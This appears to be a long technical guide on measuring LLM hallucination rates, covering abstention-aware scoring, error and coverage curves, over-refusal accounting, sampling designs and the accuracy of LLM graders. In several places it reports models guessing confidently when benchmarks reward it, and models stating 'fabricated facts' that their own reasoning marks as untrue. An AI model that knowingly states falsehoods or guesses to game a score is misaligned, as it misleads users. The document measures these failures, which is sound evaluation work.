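Tests that give credit only for right answers reward guessing, just as the training of reasoning models does. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This also applies to a model with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

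Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination tests would help much. A model that declines when unsure would do well on those tests but score below one that guesses on the better-known benchmarks.

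Their remedy is to change the scoring of the existing benchmarks and state the rule in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right should then answer when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

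At t = 0.75, the average scores per question on SimpleQA are:

- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 3 × 0.26 = −0.56
- o4-mini: 0.24 − 3 × 0.75 = −2.01

This reverses the accuracy ranking. But both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would beat both models. The scores also don't show how either model would have behaved if the prompt had stated the penalty.

AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so a model that always abstains scores zero. In November 2025, such a model would have ranked fourth of 36, because the best score was 4.8. Now it would be 67 points behind the leader.

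### Who sets the threshold?

One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. On the original AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score, 42 and 43. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 7.5%, while Astra was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%. Argon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times the credit for a right one. At t = 0.75, Argon would score 28 and Astra 6.

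Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would cause, which varies with the application and its users. But they argue that stating a threshold in the prompt makes the grading objective, even if the number was chosen at random. A model that adjusts to the stated threshold could score best at every threshold. Without one, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that rarely does depends on the penalty.

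The objection is weaker for a single application, because its owner can estimate the costs. Suppose a right answer saves the support assistant's company 1 unit of money, a false one costs L, and passing the customer to a person costs h. Answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)L > −h, or p > (L − h)/(L + 1)

If L is 4 and handing over carries no penalty, the threshold is 0.8. If handing over carries a penalty of half a unit, the threshold falls to 0.7. The company can also set different thresholds for different subjects, with a much higher one for electrical repairs than for opening hours.

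Publishers of general rankings still have to pick weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an overall index of model ability that gives up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of these 15 points. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each earn about 10, although their net scores are 13 points apart.

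Mainstream tests seem to be starting to allow abstentions. Artificial Analysis has a separate index that includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining.

### Can a model judge its own confidence?

Threshold scoring helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and many models have been poor at this. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. On the original AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, although it was told to answer only if confident. The loss of calibration in post-training, which Kalai and Vempala also noted, may partly explain this.

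Kalai and colleagues reply that it can be easier for a model to recognize that it can't answer a question than to answer it correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence. The low rates of the two Gemini models are better evidence, because they show that a capable model can decline most of the questions it would get wrong. They don't show how many questions it declines that it would have answered correctly.

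A team can test a model's judgement by asking the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds, t. Each answer the model attempts should have a better than t chance of being right, so at t = 0.9 at least 90% of attempts should be correct. If only 70% are, the model is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues call the desired behaviour "behavioural calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it.

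A confidence score can be useful even if it is badly calibrated. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, but those with 99% are right 97% of the time. The team can set the cut-off at 99%, because answers with higher scores are still more likely to be right.

### Right and wrong refusals

The assistant can decline a query it should have answered, or answer one it should have declined. The table assumes that the assistant currently declines 5% of answerable queries and that every answer to an out-of-scope query is false. Percentages are shares of all production queries. A suitable clarifying question counts as a right answer.

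| | Assistant answers | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| Query it could and should answer (88%) | Right answer: 81.0%; hallucination: 2.6% | Over-refusal: 4.4% |
| Query it should decline (12%) | Missed refusal: 3.0% | Correct refusal: 9.0% |

The two hallucination figures add up to the 5.6% seen earlier. For refusals, a report should give both the share of answerable queries that the assistant declines (4.4/88 = 5%) and the share of out-of-scope queries that it answers (3/12 = 25%), because either rate is misleading without the other.

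Some responses, such as "Probably two years, but check your receipt", are neither plain answers nor refusals. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. The team should decide how to label hedged answers before grading, or a developer could lower the measured hallucination rate by adding "probably" to every sentence.

### The error and coverage curve

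Coverage is the share of queries that an assistant attempts. If the assistant gives each answer a confidence score and declines when the score is below a cut-off, raising the cut-off lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every cut-off gives a curve. If the confidence score is unrelated to whether answers are correct, the curve is flat, because declining removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

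The table gives four points on an invented curve for the assistant. The first four columns of figures are shares of all queries.

| Setting | Right answers | Hallucinations | Correct refusals | Over-refusals | Coverage | Error rate when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15.6% |
| Current | 81.0% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 86.6% | 6.5% |
| Cautious | 74.0% | 2.2% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
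| Very cautious | 50.0% | 0.6% | 11.8% | 37.6% | 50.6% | 1.2% |

The team can choose a setting by comparing the right answers lost at each step with the hallucinations avoided. Moving from the current setting to the cautious one loses 7.0 points of right answers and avoids 3.4 points of hallucinations. If refusals themselves do no harm, this step is worthwhile when a hallucination does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The next step loses 24 points of right answers to avoid 1.6 points of hallucinations, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 15 times the good.

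With L = 4, the cautious setting is therefore the best of the four. It remains the best with a penalty of half a unit per handover, but its advantage over the current setting shrinks from 6.6 to 1.4 units per 100 queries. A team that cannot assign a penalty to errors can instead set a maximum acceptable error rate and choose the setting with the greatest coverage that stays within it. Either way, the team should measure the result on queries it did not use to choose the setting.

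A single test run gives only one point on a model's curve of error rate against coverage, the share of questions it answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got 54% of those wrong, while o4-mini answered 99% and got 76% of those wrong. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed at the questions it declined and got 4% of them right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy across all questions. The two models may therefore know about equally much and differ mainly in how willing they are to guess.

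### How current models make the trade

Google's two Gemini 4 models differ in how they balance refusals against errors. Compared with Argon, Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and about 2.5 points more of them wrongly. Roughly four fifths of the additional answers were therefore right, so the change is an improvement unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about four times the credit for a right one. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine times the credit, and Argon would still score higher. Carbon may also have learned more facts than Argon, in which case the difference is not purely a trade between refusals and errors.

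Reasoning effort may change how often the same model refuses instead of answering. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort when Artificial Analysis first tested it, and the current results list 4% at medium effort. Medium effort is better only if it doesn't lose too many correct answers.

The models with the lowest hallucination rates can be of little use. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but a model that small probably answered very few questions correctly.

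None of these results measures over-refusal directly. Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, but when a model refuses one, we can't tell whether it would have answered correctly. The support assistant's team can find out by rerunning the answerable queries that the assistant declined, with an instruction to answer anyway. In the invented example, the assistant would answer 3.4 of the 4.4 points correctly and 1.0 falsely. A lower cut-off would recover the 3.4 points, but recovering the other 1.0 would require better search or clearer manuals.

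## How can a small sample give the rate for all traffic?

Checking one response against the manuals can take a person several minutes, so the support assistant's team can label only a small part of its traffic. If the team picks that part at random, it can calculate how far the measured hallucination rate is likely to be from the rate across all queries. The calculation assumes that every label is right, so grading mistakes add further error.

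### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every response in the logs has the same chance of selection. If x of n responses contain a hallucination, the estimated rate is p = x/n, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. If the team drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 56 hallucinations in 1,000 responses, the estimate is 5.6% and the interval runs from 4.2% to 7.0%.

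The amount of traffic hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A sample of 1,000 gives about as precise a rate for 10 million queries as for 100,000. The number of labels matters a lot, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many. The team would need about 2,000 labels for a margin of plus or minus 1 point and 8,100 for half a point.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. Miller also considers grading several answers to each question, which reduces only the part of the variance (the squared standard error) that comes from the model answering differently each time. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds of the total variance. If labeling is the main cost, the team should use each label on a new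 query.

### Intervals for low counts

The formula above works badly when errors are few. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the assistant never hallucinates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

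They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed number of errors is within 1.96 standard errors of the number expected at that rate. For 56 errors in 1,000 responses, it runs from 4.3% to 7.2%. The simpler normal approximation gives 4.2% to 7.0%, so the choice of formula makes little difference in this case.

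The choice of formula matters more for less common errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured several kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. One was "fabricated facts", which covers only statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. GPT-5.4 produced 322 of these per 100,000 responses, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three. The simple formula would then give an interval of −0.04% to 0.64%, though a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval would be 0.10% to 0.88%.

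For 30 responses with no errors, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11.4%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the rule of three's 10%, which is a one-sided limit.

### Sampling each class separately

A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 600 common questions, which produce only six errors. The team can get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by sampling each class, or stratum, separately and taking more from the classes where results vary most. The estimate for all traffic is again the average of the classes' rates, weighted by their shares of traffic. Its standard error is

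√(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)

where w is a class's share of traffic, p its measured rate and n its number of labels.

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of labels among classes to minimize the standard error. Each class should get labels in proportion to w × s, where s is the standard deviation of its results. For results that are either right or wrong, s = √(r(1 − r)), where r is the class's true rate. The standard deviation is largest when r is 50% and zero when r is 0% or 100%.

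| Class of query | Share of traffic (w) | Rate (r) | Standard deviation (s) | w × s | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, documented | 60% | 1% | 0.099 | 0.060 | 326 |
| Rare, documented | 20% | 6% | 0.237 | 0.047 | 259 |
| Out of scope | 12% | 25% | 0.433 | 0.052 | 284 |
| Ambiguous or multi-turn | 8% | 10% | 0.300 | 0.024 | 131 |

This allocation narrows the interval from ±1.4 to ±1.1 points. It would need about 635 labels to match the precision of a random sample of 1,000.

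Most of the gain comes from sampling the classes out of proportion to their traffic. If the team stratified but kept the traffic's proportions (600, 200, 120 and 80), the interval would be 1.3 points. Taking 250 from every class gives 1.2 points, which is almost as good as Neyman's rule and doesn't require knowing the rates.

The extra labels also reduce the margin of error on the hallucination rate for the worst class, out-of-scope queries, from almost 8 points with 120 queries to about 5 points with 284.

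The team has to weight the results, because the table's sample has more than twice the normal share of out-of-scope queries. About 10.3% of the responses in the sample would contain a hallucination, and weighting brings the estimate back to 5.6%.

To draw the sample, the team needs to sort all its traffic into classes, for example with a small model that reads each query. Even if the sorting contains mistakes, the estimate stays correct on average as long as every query is in exactly one class and the team uses the class sizes the sorting produced. Mistakes make the classes more alike, so the team has to check more answers to get an equally precise estimate.

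### Choosing the allocation without knowing the rates

Neyman's rule requires the rates the team is trying to measure, but a rough guess is often good enough. If the team wrongly believed that the assistant hallucinated on only 2% of out-of-scope queries, it would give that class 114 labels, and the interval would still be 1.3 points.

A small pilot can be worse than a guess. If the team first labels ten responses in each class, there is a 54% chance that the ten rare questions produce no errors. The measured standard deviation is then zero, and the rule gives the class no more labels. Even if the team judges the other three classes correctly, its estimate will average 4.4%. The calculated interval of about 0.8 points excludes the true 5.6%, and the team could not tell this from its results.

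Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, found that methods which treated estimates from small pilot samples as exact could become more than ten times less efficient than the best allocation. Their method chooses one label at a time. It keeps a range of plausible standard deviations for each class and picks one at random. It then labels a response from the class where, given those values, another label would reduce the variance most. A class with few labels has a wide range, so the method still chooses it occasionally. On a set of real online comments, the method's squared error was within about 8% of the best possible and 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers of labels per class.

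A team that doesn't want to run such a procedure can set a minimum sample size for each class, or add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct response to each class's pilot. If all ten responses in a pilot are correct, the estimated error rate is then 1/12, or about 8%, instead of zero.

Labelling costs can also differ between classes. For a class where each label costs c, Morikawa and colleagues give the best number of labels as proportional to w × s/√c. Someone who labels an out-of-scope query has to search all the manuals to confirm that the answer is missing. If that takes four times as long as other checks, the class should get half as many labels relative to the other classes as the table gives it.

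### Reweighting a test set with a different mix

The same weights can correct an existing test set whose mix differs from traffic. Each item gets the weight

weight = class's share of traffic / class's share of the test set

and the estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the hallucinated responses, divided by the number of items.

Suppose the team has a test set that is 40% common questions, 20% rare, 30% out of scope and 10% ambiguous. The assistant would hallucinate on 10.1% of it. Weighting the four types by 1.5, 1, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively gives a rate of 5.6%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, proposes that benchmark publishers report scores weighted this way for a few typical uses.

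Large weights make the result unstable. If a 400-item test set contains only four rare questions, each with a weight of 20, one error among them adds 5 percentage points to the overall rate.

Reweighting is also accurate only if the test items in each class are as difficult as the real queries in that class. Suppose support staff wrote out-of-scope questions that were trickier than real ones, and the assistant hallucinated on 40% of them. The reweighted rate would be 7.4%, which would be too high even though the mix of classes was right.

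Reweighting can't correct for a class that is missing from the test set, because the formula then divides by zero. The demonstration set had no out-of-scope or ambiguous queries, which make up 20% of traffic. Reweighting its two classes to their relative shares of traffic gives 2.3%, less than half the true rate. The team can conclude only that the overall rate is between 1.8%, if the assistant never hallucinates on the missing queries, and 21.8%, if it always does.

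Public benchmarks can have large gaps of this kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Weighting cannot turn such prompts into a sample of ordinary traffic. This is not a fault in the benchmarks, since safety prompts are meant to be unusual.

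### Several queries from one customer

The formulas so far treat each response as independent, but answers to the same customer, or in the same conversation, are often right or wrong together. Someone with a discontinued heater may ask five questions about it, and if the search doesn't find its manual, all five answers may be wrong.

If each customer contributes m queries, the variance of the estimate increases by a factor of

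design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike the results for one customer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different customers, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the 1,000 responses come from 200 customers with five queries each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the sample is worth about 455 independent queries, and the interval is 2.1 points instead of 1.4.

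The team can also calculate the standard error directly from its labels. Score each response 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if not, and subtract the overall rate. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over customers of (sum of that customer's differences)²)

When errors are concentrated in one customer's queries, that customer's sum, and so its square, is much larger. Miller compared the clustered standard error with the ordinary one for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. It was 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages; and 3.05 times on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. A team that ignored the clustering in DROP would need about nine times as many questions to get the precision it thought it had.

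Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many 100-problem test sets from GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many versions of a school mathematics problem. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. Intervals that ignored the templates were no wider with ten templates than with 100, and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

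On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the project a task came from typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results, compared with about three quarters for the templates. Because the effect varies this much, the team has to measure ρ on its own queries.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu used a related method, resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. The better solution is to draw queries from as many customers as possible.

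Taking one query from each customer avoids the clustering but gives every customer equal weight, so a repair shop that asks 200 questions a month would count the same as someone who asks one. To get the rate across queries, the team has to weight each response by the number of queries the customer sent.

### Rare, costly errors

Some errors, such as repair instructions that could give a customer an electric shock, matter even at a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a simple random sample needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of containing even one such error. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its value, the team would need to find about 96 such errors, which takes around 960,000 responses.

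A cheaper way is to label suspicious responses more often, with known probabilities. If π is the probability that the team selected a particular response, then

estimated number of errors = sum of 1/π over the errors found

An error that had a one in five chance of selection counts as five errors. Adding up these counts and dividing by the number of responses in the logs estimates the rate. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which is correct on average as long as every response has some chance of selection.

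Suppose the assistant writes a million responses in a month, and 100 of them are dangerous. A keyword rule flags 10,000 responses that mention wiring or opening the casing, and these include 80 of the dangerous ones. The team labels 2,000 flagged responses and 2,000 others:

- Each flagged response has a one in five chance of selection. The team should find about 16 dangerous ones, which stand for 80, give or take about 35.
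- Each of the others has a chance of about 1 in 495. The team will probably find none of the 20 dangerous ones. About 4% of the time it will find one, which adds 495 to the estimate.

The team has learned a lot about the flagged responses, whereas a simple random sample of 4,000 would probably have contained no dangerous ones. The team knows much less about the 990,000 unflagged responses. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous responses in a sample of 2,000 of them is compatible with nearly 1,500 in the whole group. To lower that limit, the team must label more unflagged responses. A wider keyword rule would help only if it caught more of the dangerous ones.

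Researchers have applied the same idea to the model's answers instead of the queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to estimate how often the original model produces them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Each estimate is for one query, so a team would still need a representative sample of queries to get a rate for all traffic.

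*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two weaknesses in such reweighting. The estimate is noisy when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it misses failures that the altered model rarely produces. The 20 unflagged responses in the example cause both problems.

Even OpenAI's samples are too small for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that about 700,000 responses were enough to detect a new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in roughly 0.003% of them, provided their audit caught anything that appeared at least ten times. For much rarer failures, they suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as in the example above.

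### Measured savings from active sampling

Active sampling uses a small model's predictions to choose which responses people should label. Papers usually report the savings as a reduction in squared error. In a random sample, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a method that reduces it by 30% needs about 30% fewer labels to reach the same error.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a small model to predict which inputs a larger one would get wrong, and made those inputs more likely to be selected. This typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Their tasks were classification problems, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and the models were fairly old.

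Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method to models that write out their answers, but it did no better than random sampling. The small model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger one. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were selected had very large weights.

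Their alternative had the small model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed, and applied an approximate form of Neyman's rule. On four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling, with an average saving of 22.9%. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the saving for free-form support answers is unknown.

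*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to hallucination. It used human judgements of whether answers from 19 question-answering systems were supported by the evidence they cited. Every answer had an automatic score, and the study compared ways of using these scores to choose which 250 of each system's 1,000 answers to label.

The simplest method, dividing the answers into ten groups by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size, reduced squared error by between a third and two thirds for most systems. Using the scores to allocate labels unequally was riskier. Compared with proportional sampling, it reduced squared error by 49.5% in the best case and increased it by 71.7% in the worst. In the worst case, the rule cut the top group's labels from 25 to five because its scores were almost perfect, although people had found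 only 77% of that group's answers supported.

One published active method beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score groups for only four. A team should therefore check which sampling method a claimed saving is measured against.

More complex methods can also produce misleading intervals. One method, which adjusted its allocation after a pilot, had a lower squared error than score-based allocation for 17 systems, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups.

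The best sample also depends on the decision it will inform. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman's rule can give too few labels to the prompts that matter most for deciding whether to release an update. This matters for the support assistant if the team only wants to know whether the rate is under its 6% limit.

### Queries missing from the logs

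All these methods estimate the rate for the traffic the team can sample, which is rarely all traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had opted out, temporary chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' applications and, for technical reasons, any conversation with a file attached.

If a share g of queries is missing, the error this causes is

rate for all traffic − rate in the logs = g × (rate among missing queries − rate in the logs)

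Suppose the support assistant's logs leave out the 10% of queries that come with a photo. If the assistant hallucinates on 5.6% of logged queries and 15% of photo queries, the true rate is 6.5%. Labelling more logged responses would not correct the underestimate. With 10,000 labels, the interval would be narrow, from 5.1% to 6.1%, but would still exclude the true rate.

Customers who leave are harder to notice. Someone who gets a false answer may phone the company next time or buy another brand, so the queries that the assistant handles worst gradually disappear from the traffic. If this reduces out-of-scope queries from 12% to 8% of the total, the overall rate falls from 5.6% to 4.7%, even though the assistant hasn't improved and the company has lost customers.

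The team can often count excluded queries even when it isn't allowed to read them. If it knows how many had attachments or came from customers who opted out, it can publish the share of queries that its rate doesn't cover. It can also ask some customers for permission to review their conversations, or have staff send the assistant typical photos. The results would not come from a random sample of the missing queries, but they would show whether the rate for those queries is more likely to be 15% than 5%.

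## How much does an automated grader distort the rate?

A team that cannot afford thousands of human labels usually has a language model do the grading, and that model makes mistakes. Unlike sampling error, these mistakes don't average out as the sample grows.

### How a grader works

A typical grader splits a response into claims, gathers evidence about each claim, labels it, and combines the labels into a rate. OpenAI published the instructions for the grader it used on LongFact and FActScore, in which the model o3 does most of the work:

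1. **Extract.** o3 lists the factual claims that are relevant to the prompt, each as a self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns. It leaves out fiction and lists a repeated claim only once.
2. **Gather evidence.** Another instance of o3 receives ten claims at a time, with the original prompt and response, and may run up to three web searches per claim.
3. **Label.** It marks each claim as true, false or unsure, and supplies links and extracts.
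4. **Aggregate.** OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong, without explaining how it counts the unsure ones.

Mistakes can enter at every step. If the first step misstates a claim, the second instance may find an error that wasn't in the response, so it is instructed to ignore such errors. But claims that the first step leaves out never get checked.

The support assistant's grader would search the manuals instead of the web. It should search all of them, not just the pages the assistant retrieved, to catch errors like the wrong battery.

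### What 75% agreement can establish

The 75% agreement mentioned earlier was between people and a different grader, which also had web access and which OpenAI used for the ChatGPT-like prompts. The people independently judged claims that this grader had extracted. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

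The 75% agreement rate means that the grader and the people often disagreed. It doesn't separate missed errors, which lower the measured hallucination rate, from false alarms, which raise it. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If 5% were false, a grader that approved every claim would agree with perfect human checkers 95% of the time.

The figure also fits poorly with OpenAI's published rates. Depending on the model, the grader marked 4.5% to 12.9% of claims as incorrect, so in a random sample of all graded claims, people could have overruled a flag on at most 12.9%. The remaining disagreement, at least 12 percentage points, would have to come from claims that the grader approved and people rejected. That is hard to reconcile with a grader that finds more errors than people. The sample may have contained an unusually large share of flagged claims,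 or people may have been able to answer "unsure", but OpenAI doesn't describe the sample.

But OpenAI's reading of the disagreements is plausible. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported statements in news summaries that people had already labelled. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases where the original label and the two models' judgments did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the final verdict matched the models' judgment in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other.

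This probably overstates how often the models were right. The two researchers who adjudicated saw the models' explanations before deciding, and the models' verdicts counted as votes when the two could not agree. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed, the final verdict matched its verdict in only four of 22 cases.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe a grader better than its agreement with people. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated responses that it catches, and specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. Then

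reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the support assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| Queries | True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, documented | 1% | 5.8% | 86% |
| Demonstration | 1.5% | 6.1% | 80% |
| Production | 5.6% | 9.2% | 51% |
| Out of scope | 25% | 23.8% | 16% |

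In production, the grader catches 4.5 of the 5.6 percentage points of real hallucinations and adds 4.7 points of false alarms. The demonstration has fewer hallucinations to catch but almost as many false alarms, so the measured rate is only one and a half times as high in production as in the demonstration, although the true rate is nearly four times as high.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below a certain point and understates it when the true rate is above that point. For this grader, the point is 20%. Most applications have lower rates, so false alarms matter more than misses. The grader would report a rate of 5% for an assistant that never hallucinated. If the team applied its 6% launch limit to the uncorrected rate, an assistant would pass only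 if its true rate were 1.3% or less.

### How accurate are current graders?

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models", which choose between fixed labels instead of writing text. One test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the supplied documents did not support. Three of the graders had the same average of sensitivity and specificity, about 82.6%. The last two columns apply their error rates to the support assistant.

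| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported for demonstration (true rate 1.5%) | Reported for production (true rate 5.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| Jev | 79.4% | 85.6% | 15.4% | 18.0% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 68.5% | 96.8% | 4.2% | 6.9% |

GPT-6 Sol catches the most hallucinations, so it is useful for finding them, but its raw hallucination rate would be almost six times too high. The Decider misses nearly a third of hallucinations but gives the most accurate overall rate, at under 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's human labellers missed, as happened in Atasoy and colleagues' data.

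A grader's accuracy also depends on the dataset used to test it. When GPT-6 Sol checked for false statements about the world without documents to consult, it passed 88% of the sound responses in one dataset and 52% in another. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detectors, warns that researchers often train and evaluate them on substantially different problems.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) got reliable labels by asking 29 models for his own biography and marking the false statements himself. He then gave five graders the biographies and a list of every false statement found in them, and asked which ones each biography contained. The graders' score, F1, combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

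| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |

This was easier than ordinary grading because the graders only had to match statements to a list of known errors. The best grader still missed one in eight of them. Monperrus points out that the method can't detect an error that isn't on the list.

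*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code completions, has equally reliable labels because its makers ran the code and had people review it. The stronger graders accepted at least 89% of the correct completions, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 6% of the hallucinated ones.

Older results can make graders look much worse. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2024) reported that the best detector's sensitivity and specificity averaged 58%, where guessing would give 50%. But the researchers deliberately chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the result reflects performance on hard cases rather than general accuracy.

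### Correcting the reported rate

If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For production, the formula gives (0.092 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.75 = 5.6%. The same calculation turns the demonstration's 6.1% back into 1.5%. The formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

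In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[R(1 − R)/N + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where R is the reported rate on N responses, h is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and hallucinated responses that people labelled.

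Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. The grader labels a large sample, and people label a small one that the grader has also labelled. The small sample shows how far off the grader is on average:

estimate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate − people's rate on the small sample)

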